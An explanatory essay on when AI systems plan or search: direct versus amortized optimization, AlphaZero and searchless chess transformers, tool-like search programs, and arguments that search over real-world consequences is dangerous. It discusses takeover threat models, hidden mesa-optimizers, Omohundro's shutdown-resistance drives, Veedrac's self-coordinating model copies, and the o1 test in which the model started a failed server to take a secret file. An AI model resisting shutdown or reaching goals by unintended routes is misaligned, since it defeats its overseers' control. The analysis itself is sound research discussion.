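### Four questions about a claimed planner

None of these definitions is easy to apply to a trained network, but together they suggest four narrower questions that researchers can investigate separately.

1. *Does it represent the future?* A thermostat needs only the present temperature. A planner must contain some information about moves or states that have not happened yet, and a probe may be able to read it.
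2. *Does that representation cause its actions?* Researchers can test this with an intervention. If the behaviour changes to match the altered information, the system has *look-ahead*, meaning that it represents future moves or states and uses them in choosing the present one.
3. *Does it generate and compare alternatives?* Look-ahead can exist without this, because a network might represent the one future it is heading for and never consider another. Evidence of search would have to include options that the network evaluated and rejected.
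4. *Can its objective be changed separately?* Flint calls this retargetability. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different place, while no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different spot in the valley. Engineers could tell the search robot to save fuel instead of time and leave its route-finding alone, but they would have to retrain the rule robot. Whether trained networks contain a search with a replaceable objective is a separate hypothesis.

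The answers can differ for the same system. A missile that calculates where its target will be and steers there by formula represents the future and acts on it, and its operators may be able to give it a new target. But it doesn't compare alternatives, so it is not an optimizer under the Hubinger definition.

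## Computing an answer at runtime or recalling a learned one

A missile that steers by formula computes little in flight because an engineer worked out the formula beforehand. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay Beren Millidge wrote at the AI company Conjecture, classifies systems by when the work happens. *Direct optimization* solves the present problem at runtime, by search or a similar procedure. *Amortized optimization* learns a mapping from problems to solutions in advance, so that each new answer takes little computation.

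Let x be the present problem, A the set of possible answers and U(x, a) the score of answer a. A direct optimizer outputs

argmax over a in A of U(x, a).

An amortized optimizer starts from solved cases (x₁, a₁), (x₂, a₂) and so on. Training looks for the weights φ with which a function f reproduces the known answers with the smallest total error L,

φ* = argmin over φ of Σ L(aᵢ, f_φ(xᵢ)),

and the system answers a new problem by calculating f_φ*(x). Both procedures contain an optimization, but the second one finishes before x arrives. In the delivery district, the search robot optimizes directly, while the rule robot runs on an amortized solution.

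Millidge borrowed the distinction from statistics. Suppose a doctor wants to know how probable various illnesses are, given a patient's symptoms. Exact probabilities often take too long to compute, so *variational inference* approximates them with the closest member of a family of simpler distributions. A computer can search for that member afresh for each patient, or a network can learn from many patients to go straight from symptoms to a suitable member. Statisticians call the second approach *amortized inference*, because the computation used in training is spread over all later patients.

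Suppose a search takes 1,000 units of computation per query, and a learned map takes 1 unit per query after a million units of training. For n queries, the totals are 1,000n and 1,000,000 + n, so the map uses less computation overall after about 1,000 queries. If the designers also have to produce 10,000 solved cases for training by running the same search, that takes another ten million units, and the map uses less overall only after about 11,000 queries. Millidge regards obtaining the solved cases as the main difficulty of the amortized approach.

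### How AlphaZero combines the two

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position and gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. This network is the amortized part. The direct part is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeats three steps.

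1. *Select.* The program starts from the current position and follows moves that are already in its tree. At each position s, it takes the move a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).
2. *Expand.* When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it.
3. *Back up.* It carries the network's estimate back along the path and updates the average result and the visit count of every move on the way. The sign flips at each move, since a good position for one player is bad for the other.

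After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the program plays the move with the most visits. The name comes from older versions, which played random moves from the new position to the end of the game instead of using a network.

The selection formula, shown here in the version that *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) used for a small program of the same kind, adds two terms. The first, Q(s, a), is the average result of the move so far. The second is large when the network gives the move a high probability P(s, a) and the program has made few visits N(s, a) to it, out of N(s) visits to the position. With c = 1.5 and 100 visits to the position, a pawn capture with probability 0.6, 79 visits and an average result of 0.10 scores 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10/80, or about 0.21. A quiet move with probability 0.2, 19 visits and an average of 0.05 scores 0.20, so the program examines the capture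 again. If a strong reply by the opponent had lowered the capture's average to 0.05, its score would be 0.16 and the program would examine the quiet move next.

AlphaZero's weights are random at first. The program plays against itself, runs a tree search for every move, and records the share π of visits that each move received. When the game ends, it also records the result z. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

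(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + k‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the estimate v towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the visit shares, and the third keeps the weights small. The network thus learns to predict in one step what the search took hundreds of steps to find. The next searches start from better predictions and find better moves, which the network is then trained on.

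Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, described a similar loop a few months earlier for the board game Hex. They compared a network that learned only which move the search had chosen with one that learned the visit shares. Both predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the second was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. Visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training penalizes the network only slightly for confusing them. The learned guesses also improved the search, which won 97% of games against the unguided version when a network guided it. An unguided search with twice as many rounds won only 56% against the original.

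This kind of guidance lets a program search far less. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading chess engine, examined 70 million, and AlphaZero did not lose any of their 100 games. But a program still plays much better with search than with the network alone. Braun's program had a rating of 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 rounds of search per move.

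### Chess without a search tree

A much larger learned map can play strong chess without a search tree. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, used 10 million games from the website Lichess. For each of the roughly 530 million positions in them, Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. The researchers then trained a 270-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. Their program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

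The program reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It could not have done this by memorizing positions, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

The program still searches one move deep, since it generates every legal move and compares their predicted results. It doesn't explore a tree of replies and counter-replies, so the network has to predict in one step what Stockfish finds by exploring that tree. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to name the best move directly, without explicitly comparing moves. It did worse, largely because it had far fewer training examples.

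Saving computation was not the purpose either. The estimates took about 8,864 days of processor time, or roughly 1.5 seconds per position. Even a network that took no time to run would have to choose about 500 million moves to save that much time.

Some of the remaining failures came from choosing each move in isolation. The network receives only the current board, so it cannot detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. In won positions it may rate many moves at nearly 100%, and so start one route to checkmate and switch to another on the next turn. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish, which uses search, choose the move when the five best moves all scored above 99%. The network also made occasional tactical mistakes, and it was weaker than Stockfish, the engine it was trained on.

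| Player in the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues | Tree search during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value estimates only | no | 1,992 |
| Transformer with 270 million weights | no | 2,299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value estimates only | no | 2,418 |
| AlphaZero, 400 rounds per move | yes | 2,470 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | yes | 2,711 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 rounds per move | yes | 2,858 |

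Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. Its network beat the transformer even without tree search, and adding search raised its rating by 440 points. The transformer was rated 2,299 against other programs on Lichess, almost 600 points below its rating against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested one in slow games, which the claim would require.

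Searchless play has improved since. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 191 million weights trained on games from Leela's searches. It scored 2,374 when it output a move directly and 2,466 when it compared all legal moves, on a scale where the older transformer is rated 2,299. The direct version needed less than a fiftieth of the older transformer's computation per move.

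Miłosz and colleagues argue that a player that doesn't search shouldn't be trained to imitate one that does. A sacrifice may be right only if the player will find every follow-up move, and a weaker player reaches positions that never came up in the search's games. They continued training Leela's network on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points in games.

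### A table with every answer

In the extreme case, a system stores the answer to every possible problem and never generalizes. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) to argue against the idea behind the Turing test, that a machine is intelligent if it can converse as sensibly as a person. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line.

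Block said this machine has the intelligence of a toaster, since all the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. No one could build a table of that size, but Block only needed it to be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence based on behaviour alone. Looking up an entry in the table does not count as search here.

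The size does matter to engineers. Marcel Schoppers proposed in 1987 that robots in unpredictable surroundings should carry *universal plans*, which specify in advance what to do in every situation. A robot with such a plan never has to replan when something goes wrong. Matthew Ginsberg replied in "Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea" (1989) that the plans grow impossibly large. A robot with 100 yes-or-no sensors faces 2^100 situations, or about 10^30.

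A cleverer encoding does not help in general. If the robot chooses between two actions, it has 2^(2^100) possible plans. Descriptions of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b plans, so almost every plan needs a description of about 2^100 bits. Defenders of reactive robots answered that useful plans are unusual, because real tasks have a structure that a short program, such as the rule robot's habit, can exploit.

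The chess results support both sides of this dispute. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of chess positions at about 10^47, so a table built from all the atoms of the Earth would have about a thousand atoms per entry. Ruoss and colleagues' network can handle any of these positions with 270 million weights, which shows how much of good chess can be compressed. But the network's tactical mistakes show that the compression loses something.

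Block's machine also shows why amortization alone does not guarantee safety. Suppose somebody filled a table with the choices of a dangerous planner. The table would not compare options at runtime, but in the situations it covered, it would produce the same choices as the planner.

### Does a learned map stay close to its training?

Millidge nevertheless expects amortized systems to be much safer overall. He argues that a direct optimizer with enough computation can diverge without limit from its past behaviour. An amortized system can depart from its training data only as far as its network generalizes, and he doubts that networks generalize accurately very far. More computation fits the network more closely to the data, which should make the system safer if dangerous actions are improbable in the data. The main remaining danger is that the network misgeneralizes and gives dangerous behaviour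 more probability than the data warrant. On this view, designers should attend to the dataset as well as the reward. He adds that shard theory, an account of how trained systems acquire values, mostly describes amortized systems.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) examines how a chess network handles unfamiliar positions, though it was not designed to test this claim. The researchers trained the network to predict Stockfish's best move, using data that excluded certain positions, such as those with three white queens. On ordinary positions, all its moves were legal and 56% matched Stockfish's first choice. On invented boards with as many as 15 white knights, 90% were legal but 2% matched. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960,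 a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Against opponents on Lichess, however, its ratings in the two games were almost equal.

These results fit Millidge's claim that competence fades as inputs become less like the training data. When the board became strange, the network kept playing moves that were mostly legal but mostly poor, rather than stopping or falling back on a cautious move. This is less reassuring about safety, because a physical robot that did the same could be dangerous even without planning.

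A system can stay close to its training data and still end up far from anything people have done. AlphaZero's network imitates its data closely, but the data come from a search that keeps finding better moves, so each round of training takes the network further from where it began. One reader of Millidge's essay noted that a developer with more computation would probably use it to gather more experience. If that experience includes harmful actions that succeeded, the amortized system will learn those too, and removing them from the data may be as hard as keeping a search from finding them.

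Millidge's description of direct optimizers is also an idealization. He notes that planning does badly when there are many possible actions, chance events and hidden facts. Small prediction errors grow quickly over a long plan, which is why practical systems replan at every step. A planner with a poor world model may behave differently than it did before simply because its plans fail.

The most serious objection is that a learned map may contain a direct optimizer, which would make the map what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. Anyone who assumed it was safe because its training was amortized would then overestimate its safety. Millidge raises this possibility in a postscript, but he thinks powerful search would be difficult in current networks because a forward pass has a fixed length and no obvious way to repeat steps or branch.

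A commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs. The idea that it must loop and branch comes from hand-written search programs, and a fixed stack of layers can compute a very large range of functions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines one of Leela's networks that appears to use look-ahead within a single pass, although look-ahead is weaker than search. The limit on length also applies only to one pass. A language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back can continue a calculation over many passes, and Millidge names this as another way a direct optimizer might form.

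## Route planners, SAT solvers and chess engines: tools that search

Programmers wrote route planners, SAT solvers (which look for ways to satisfy a list of logical conditions) and chess engines by hand long before anyone asked whether a trained network might contain a search program. All three generate options and test them against an explicit objective. They fit the Hubinger definition of an optimizer about as well as anything does, yet nearly everyone calls them tools. Either these programs are agents, or a system needs more than internal search to count as one.

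### Searching roads

A route planner represents the road network as points joined by links, each with a value such as driving time. The standard basic method, Dijkstra's algorithm, is A* without the estimate of the remaining distance, so it searches outward from the start in every direction. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) compares it with newer methods on a map of Western Europe with 18 million points. A* with straight-line distances helps little when the goal is the fastest route, because its estimate must be based on driving the remaining distance at the highest speed on the map.

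Modern route planners do most of their computation in advance. One popular method, *contraction hierarchies*, removes junctions from the map one at a time, starting with the least important. Suppose the quickest way from one town to another passes through a village, with four minutes of driving before it and three after. When the program removes the village, it adds a seven-minute shortcut between the towns. To answer a query, the program searches from the start and the destination at once, moving only towards more important junctions, then expands the shortcuts into real streets. Google Maps uses this method, according to *Parallel Contraction Hierarchies Can Be Efficient and Scalable* (2024).

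| Method | Preparation | Storage in gigabytes | Points examined per query | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | none | 0.4 | 9.3 million | 2.2 seconds |
| Contraction hierarchies | 5 minutes | 0.4 | 280 | 110 microseconds |
| Hub labels | 37 minutes | about 20 | does not search the map | 0.56 microseconds |
| Table of all distances | 6 days | over a million | none | 0.06 microseconds |

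Hub labels store the distances from each place to a selection of hubs, so a query only has to compare the hubs that two places share. All four methods give the same answers, so it would be odd to call the program in the top row an agent and the one in the bottom row a tool.

Google Maps also has a more complicated objective than Karnofsky supposed in 2012. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how researchers learned to score routes from trips people had driven, which reflect preferences about hills, safety and scenery as well as time. Their model has 200 million states, most of them stretches of road, and its actions are turns. On a worldwide sample of drives, the route with the best learned score matched the driver's exactly 49.6% of the time, against 42.8% for travel time with hand-set penalties. The researchers learned a score instead of a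 policy because a computer can score every road once and store the results, and an ordinary graph search can then handle any destination. A learned policy would have to run again at every step of every requested route.

### Searching truth assignments

SAT is short for *satisfiability*. A SAT solver takes a formula made of *clauses*. Each clause lists conditions and is true if at least one of them holds. The solver looks for a way to set every variable to true or false that makes all the clauses true. Suppose somebody is choosing guests from Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve under four rules.

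| Rule | Clause |
|---|---|
| If Ann and Ben both come, so does Cal | not A, or not B, or C |
| If Ben comes, so does Dee | not B, or D |
| Cal and Dee can't both come | not C, or not D |
| Ben or Eve must come | B, or E |

Five variables allow 32 assignments. A modern solver doesn't go through them one by one.

1. *Decision.* The solver guesses that Ann comes. No clause forces anything yet, so it guesses that Eve comes, and then that Ben does.
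2. *Propagation.* With Ann and Ben coming, the first clause can only be true if Cal comes. The second clause likewise forces Dee to come.
3. *Conflict.* Cal and Dee are now both coming, which makes the third clause false.
4. *Learned clause.* The solver traces the conflict back to its causes. Ann and Ben together forced Cal, and Ben forced Dee, so the solver adds a new clause: not A, or not B. This rules out eight of the 32 assignments at once.
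5. *Jump back.* Eve had nothing to do with the conflict, so the solver returns to the point where it had only chosen Ann. The new clause now excludes Ben, and the fourth clause then brings Eve back. Leaving out Cal and Dee completes a solution.

Learning more clauses can slow a solver down. In *Too much information*, Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) ran a leading solver on a set of problems, collected the clauses it learned, and then reran it on the same problems with random selections of those clauses added at the start. On a surprising number of problems, the extra clauses made the solver much slower on average. Current solvers such as CaDiCaL 3.0 therefore delete clauses that seem unhelpful. They also restart from time to time, keeping their most active learned clauses and the scores they use to choose the next variable, as *G-RRM* (2026) explains.

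The solver only checks whether an assignment passes or fails, so it never ranks one solution above another. Its options are not actions, so it searches but does not plan. However, an engineer can write a formula in which one variable means "the robot is at Second Street after two minutes" and others describe the robot's moves. An assignment that satisfies this formula is a plan, although the solver runs exactly as it did for the guest list.

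### Searching chess moves

Deep Blue used the brute-force approach with special hardware. The 1997 version had 512 chess chips on a 32-node computer, and IBM said it evaluated roughly 200 million positions a second, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. At three minutes a move, that comes to about 36 billion positions.

Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and combines search with a neural network. The network, introduced in Stockfish 12, estimates how good a position is, and alpha-beta search uses the estimates to find the best move. The developers removed the older, hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 16.1. On the most powerful machines, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, the developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network.

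### Why do they seem harmless?

Perhaps these programs are safe because they choose only among roads, truth values or chess moves, none of which is an action on the world. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) defends this view for chess. Omohundro (2008) had argued that even a chess-playing robot, unless its designers took great care, would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and try to acquire resources. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* replies that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so no amount of computing power could lead it to pursue that goal by means outside the board.

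This is convincing for Stockfish on a laptop. But if Stockfish is connected to a robot arm, it still searches only chess moves, even though the arm pushes real pieces. If a child's hand is in the way, nothing in the search penalizes hitting it. Google Maps poses the opposite problem, because it searches over turns that cars make on real streets but still looks like a tool. Whether a SAT solver searches over real-world actions depends on what people use its variables to represent.

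A different explanation is that the world model leaves out the operator and the machine. Omohundro (2016) argued in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, it should try to stay on. A program can reach that conclusion by search only if it represents being turned off. Stockfish represents only the board and the state of the game, so the possibility of being turned off can't lower the score of any line of play. Version 19 even ends its own process when it receives an invalid position or command.

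Yet a trading program can also lack a model of its owner and its hardware. If it models only prices and the effects of its own orders, and buys and sells all night to make a profit, most people would call it an agent. A maintenance program, by contrast, might model the computer it runs on and the engineers' working hours, then recommend when to switch everything off, including itself. If it only prints a timetable, it seems to be a tool.

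The objective may also matter because it ends with the query. Google Maps finishes its task when it displays a route. Stockfish returns a move for a given position, which is a narrower goal than playing as much good chess as possible. But this limit may guarantee little, as the robot arm shows. A simple loop can query Stockfish after each of the opponent's moves, and the series of short queries wins games, much as Tallinn's "master" program would have turned a predictor into an agent. A navigation device also keeps the same destination through a six-hour drive and dozens of searches, searching again whenever the driver misses a turn, without anyone objecting.

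The remaining explanation is Karnofsky's, that a person carries out the result. In 1997, a member of IBM's team sat across from Kasparov and moved the pieces for Deep Blue. The operator exercised no judgment about the moves, and Kasparov was playing against the machine. A person's involvement presumably matters only if that person is able and willing to refuse. But something can also seem like a tool when no person approves its actions. Many internet routers run Dijkstra's algorithm and automatically send data along the resulting paths, and few people would call a router an agent.

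The four conditions might still work better together than separately. The trading program meets only one of them, since its options are real orders, it keeps pursuing profit, and nobody approves its trades. Deep Blue is harder to account for, because it met all four and people still treated it as Kasparov's opponent. It searched only moves, had no model of its operators, started a new search for each move, and relied on a person to move the pieces.

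### A missing clause or a small world

One conclusion is that search is not sufficient for agency, so the criterion must also specify what the system searches over. For example, an agent might be a system that searches over actions it would take itself and scores them by their predicted effects on the outside world. Under this definition, the trading program is an agent, but the guest-list solver is not, because its options aren't actions, and neither is Google Maps, because the driver makes the turns.

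However, this clause makes the test depend partly on the system's connections to the outside, as Gwern's definition does. The original criterion was attractive because it concerned only the system's internals. If a manufacturer puts the same route planner into a self-driving car, the search code doesn't have to change, but the options become things that the machine does. An engineer who read only that code couldn't tell which product it came from. Dropping the words "it will itself do" would keep the test internal, but then Google Maps would count as an agent again.

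The other conclusion is that route planners and chess engines are weak agents in small worlds, and that people call them tools because they are confined. Chess gives this view some support. Training rewarded AlphaZero only for the results of its games, but it learned to protect its king, win material that would help with almost any later plan, and obstruct its opponent. These behaviors resemble the drives that Omohundro described, with pawns as the resources and checks as the threats. The view also easily explains the robot arm, which gives a weak agent a slightly larger world.

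Calling every system that plans or searches internally an agent stretches the word. If a navigation device is an agent, learning that a new system is one gives little reason to worry. Anyone who accepts this view has to judge the risk from what the system's world model covers, which actions it can take and how long it keeps pursuing a goal. The guest-list solver also fits the view poorly, because it has no actions even in its own small world.

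The two conclusions differ most when developers extend a program, a possibility that Responsible Intelligent Systems also raises. Suppose a route planner starts to book ferries, then bargains with customers, and eventually schedules the servers it runs on. If the criterion has an extra clause, the planner becomes an agent at some point, and somebody has to decide when. On the small-worlds view, it was always an agent, and each extension enlarged the world it was confined to. The second description seems more natural when the same search code runs throughout. Either way, the safety record of chess engines is little evidence of how safe strong search would be in a larger world. Searching 500 million positions a second instead of 200 million has produced better chess, but it has brought no engine closer to taking its off switch into account, because the engine's model doesn't include the switch.

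## The argument that search over consequences is the dangerous ingredient

Chess engines and route planners search small worlds that leave out their operators. Many arguments about AI risk concern an equally strong search over the real world. One version goes like this:

1. Some goals, such as curing cancer, are so hard that reaching them takes plans nobody has found yet.
2. A search strong enough to find such plans generates many candidates and ranks them by their predicted outcomes.
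3. Many high-ranking plans gather resources or prevent interference, because both help with almost any goal.
4. The objective that does the ranking omits much of what people care about.
5. The top plan is therefore likely to be harmful, even if the machine only prints it out.

The list combines claims that several writers made separately. Yudkowsky defended most of them in September 2021, in a written conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was less pessimistic. Yudkowsky called a process "consequentialist" if it picks actions or plans for their results, which is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. He also insisted that he was describing what happens by default. He thought engineers with enough knowledge could even build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5, but he doubted they would have time to gain that knowledge.

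### Where the premises come from

Yudkowsky joked that he could easily build a safe planner, a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" This plan is both harmless and useless because no work went into it. He had in mind tasks as large as preventing everyone else from building a dangerous AI. People wouldn't need a machine for such a task if they could already write the plan themselves.

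Yudkowsky argued that the machine would have to search in reply to Ngo, who had suggested that a mind might follow something like a rule of obedience as naturally as it pursues a goal. Yudkowsky gave the example of bureaucracies, where people who don't trust an official with a goal write a book of regulations instead. Because the world is so complicated, the book would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that" to work as well as pursuing the goal directly. A system that models its situation and searches for an action needs only the goal and the model. This resembles Ginsberg's objection to universal plans for robots, and the same reply applies, that a compact learned rule may handle many of the situations. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put the premise more cautiously when he summarized the conversation for the Alignment Newsletter (2022). He wrote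 that plans that transform the world are consequentialist in the sense that consequentialist reasoning is the simplest way to get them, and so the way developers will probably find first.

The claims about interference and about omitted values both appear in an older thought experiment. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an "outcome pump", a device that uses a tiny time machine to reset time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its owner specifies heads and flips a coin, the coin comes up heads. Suppose the owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he asks the pump to put her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, which satisfies the request because he specified distance but forgot to specify that she should be alive.

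The pump also has a regret button, and its settings make any future in which the owner presses the button extremely unlikely. As he reaches for it, a burning beam falls on him. This happens because the pump discards futures in which he presses the button, not because it wants to survive or deceive him. The example shows that a process can prevent interference without any drive to do so, but it doesn't show how often that will happen. The pump's results depend on which futures are probable to begin with, and in a real fire, a firefighter carrying the mother out might be a more likely way to increase her distance from the building than an explosion.

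Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made the claim about frequency in "The Basic Reasons I Expect AGI Ruin" (2023). He considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with weights that depend on their length. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some enormously ambitious technical goal, such as running emulations of human brains at high speed. Bensinger expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, even though the plan doesn't come from a mind that hates people. He argues that most ways of doing something so difficult involve acquiring a lot of resources and removing obstacles, and few of them happen to leave room for human beings.

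Bensinger offers this as a judgement, without a calculation to support it. His claim also concerns a particular way of drawing plans, and a network trained on human writing draws from a very different distribution, in which most plans resemble things people have done. The claim matters most if the search has to go far beyond those plans, which is why the argument starts with goals that nobody knows how to reach.

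Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reason to expect a bad objective in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The owner of the outcome pump got exactly what he specified, but developers who train a network don't, because training rewards behaviour and doesn't determine what the network will pursue. The book compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and it produced people who enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with almost no usable energy. On this account, specifying an objective carefully is not enough, because the network may rank plans by a different one.

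### Plans that are only printed out

Ngo asked about a system that never acts and only prints plans for reaching a given goal in a hypothetical situation. He thought such a system would do consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist, since it would not choose its words in order to bring anything about. Yudkowsky agreed that this could be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it. But he said that if someone described the actual world to it as the hypothetical situation and followed its plan, the result would be the same as if the system had acted. He saw no obvious difference between a machine sending a DNA sequence straight to a laboratory and a person retyping the sequence into an email.

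This repeats the dispute about Google Maps, since Yudkowsky described the hypothetical planner as one line of code away from the dangerous system, but he also made a claim about the plans themselves. Raemon (the forum name of Raymond Arnold) developed that claim in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a lightly fictionalized dialogue with the researcher John Wentworth. Suppose someone lists every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Wentworth's character claims that the list is dangerous even before any agent chooses a plan from it, because most of the plans near the top acquire resources in ways unfriendly to human values. The character's reason is that those values take a lot of information to specify, while acquiring resources takes little.

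Raemon's dialogue raises two difficulties with having people read the plans and reject the bad ones. They may not recognize a harmful plan, and they may have to read a huge number before they find a good one. One commenter argued that the second difficulty is severe. If one plan in 100 million deserves approval and each takes ten hours to judge, finding a good one takes a billion hours on average, or about 114,000 years. Another replied that people can say which of two bad plans is better and the search can move in that direction, so nobody has to wait for a good plan to appear by chance. Researchers once trained a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, although at first it could do nothing that resembled one.

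That answers the arithmetic fairly well, but it makes the first difficulty worse. A search that uses human comparisons to improve its plans will strengthen whatever makes a plan look better to the judges, including any feature that misleads them.

Soares added that a complete plan for something like medical research may be impossible to print. Each experiment has several possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment, so the tree of instructions soon becomes too large. A usable plan has to compress the tree, for example by including a reasoner that decides what to do when the results come in. The plan then amounts to "build this system and let it run". Another reader pointed out that such plans are not inevitable, because for every plan that delegates the work to a powerful agent, there is a longer one that spells out what the agent would have done. Which one a search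 finds depends on how heavily it favours simplicity.

### The engine or the work

If a printed list can be dangerous, the danger doesn't obviously come from how the list was produced. Ngo asked Yudkowsky where the consequentialism is in a cat. Yudkowsky thought that the visual cortex mostly recognizes patterns, and that the systems controlling movement have to find motions that catch the mouse. But he warned against looking for the part that searches. When a cat misses a mouse, small changes occur all over its brain. The next time, the brain may look up the adjusted responses without visibly comparing alternatives. The responses still work together to catch mice because past failures shaped them that way. In terms of direct and amortized optimization, much of the cat's skill is amortized.

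A commenter under the conversation, apparently Yudkowsky himself, went further. A reader had proposed separating outcome pumps, which are defined by their effect on the world, from consequentialists, which are defined by an internal process of predicting and choosing. The commenter told the reader to forget the second category for now: "Understand the work before understanding the engines". Yudkowsky had told Ngo much the same thing, that a planner is dangerous because of the work it has to do, which is to steer the world into a small set of outcomes.

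The pseudonymous writer Veedrac turned this idea into a slogan in 2022: "optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth." Veedrac imagined a language model with excellent intuition and no goals. A user asks it how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for something more creative, the model writes a short program that asks a language model for ideas, has it write code for each idea, and runs the code. The model does this because it has learned that such programs exist and that one would be an effective answer, not because it plans to escape or become an agent.

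In the story, the user doesn't run the program, but Veedrac describes what might happen if they did. The program might crash, or order far too many paperclips. Or one copy of the model might notice that the copies are badly coordinated and write code to coordinate them. Better-organized copies would then take over from the rest, until the whole collection was improving itself. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help, because it can recommend another model. If the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, good enough advice may lead to inventions that somebody can misuse.

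One critic commented on the essay that it presents an intuition as if it were an argument. The critic thought agency and optimization power are plainly related on any reasonable definition, so one cannot vary freely while the other stays fixed. The story lends the critic some support. Veedrac grants that a user can more easily decline to run the code when no agent is working to get it run, which is a real safety benefit. And the disaster begins only when the program starts, at which point the search has moved out of the network into the software around it, which generates actions, tries them and keeps what works.

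The story therefore doesn't fully support the slogan, but it does show that examining a single network may not be enough. Inspectors could establish that the network contains no search and still be wrong about the system it runs in. They would also miss a dangerous planner's choices if the network had memorized them.

But defining the danger purely by effects has a drawback. The reader who had proposed the two categories asked whether fires and black holes count as outcome pumps, since both reliably bring their surroundings into a narrow range of states. He thought they probably do, but noted that nobody can redirect them to a different outcome. He also suspected that in physics, people arrived at the general notion of work by thinking hard about particular engines, rather than the reverse. If he is right, studying how trained networks choose their actions may be the best way to find out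 which kinds of steering are dangerous.

How much the two views differ in practice depends on whether anything other than search can find plans that nobody has seen. If nothing else can, a system that reliably solves new and difficult problems must involve search somewhere, whether in its training, in the network or in the software around it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares take the behavioural view, saying that a chess engine acts as though it wants to win, whatever is going on inside it. They also describe a security test of OpenAI's model o1, in which the server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found another opening in the test system, started the server itself and got the secret file from it. The test shows that a model can reach an assigned goal through several coordinated steps that its testers had not intended, but it doesn't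 show whether the network found those steps by comparing plans.

### Replies to the premises

In the comments on Raemon's dialogue, Ngo tried replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. He thought the argument clearly fails for beating a chess grandmaster, very likely fails for writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, and probably fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. He accepted it for taking over the galaxy. Since the argument has the same structure for every task, he asked what puts curing cancer on the dangerous side. Another commenter answered that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo agreed, but asked why the danger should begin at the difficulty of curing cancer and not at tasks half or ten times as hard. He wanted to know how agent-like the *first* system able to do each task would be, and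 we can learn little about that from what an extremely powerful optimizer would do with the same task.

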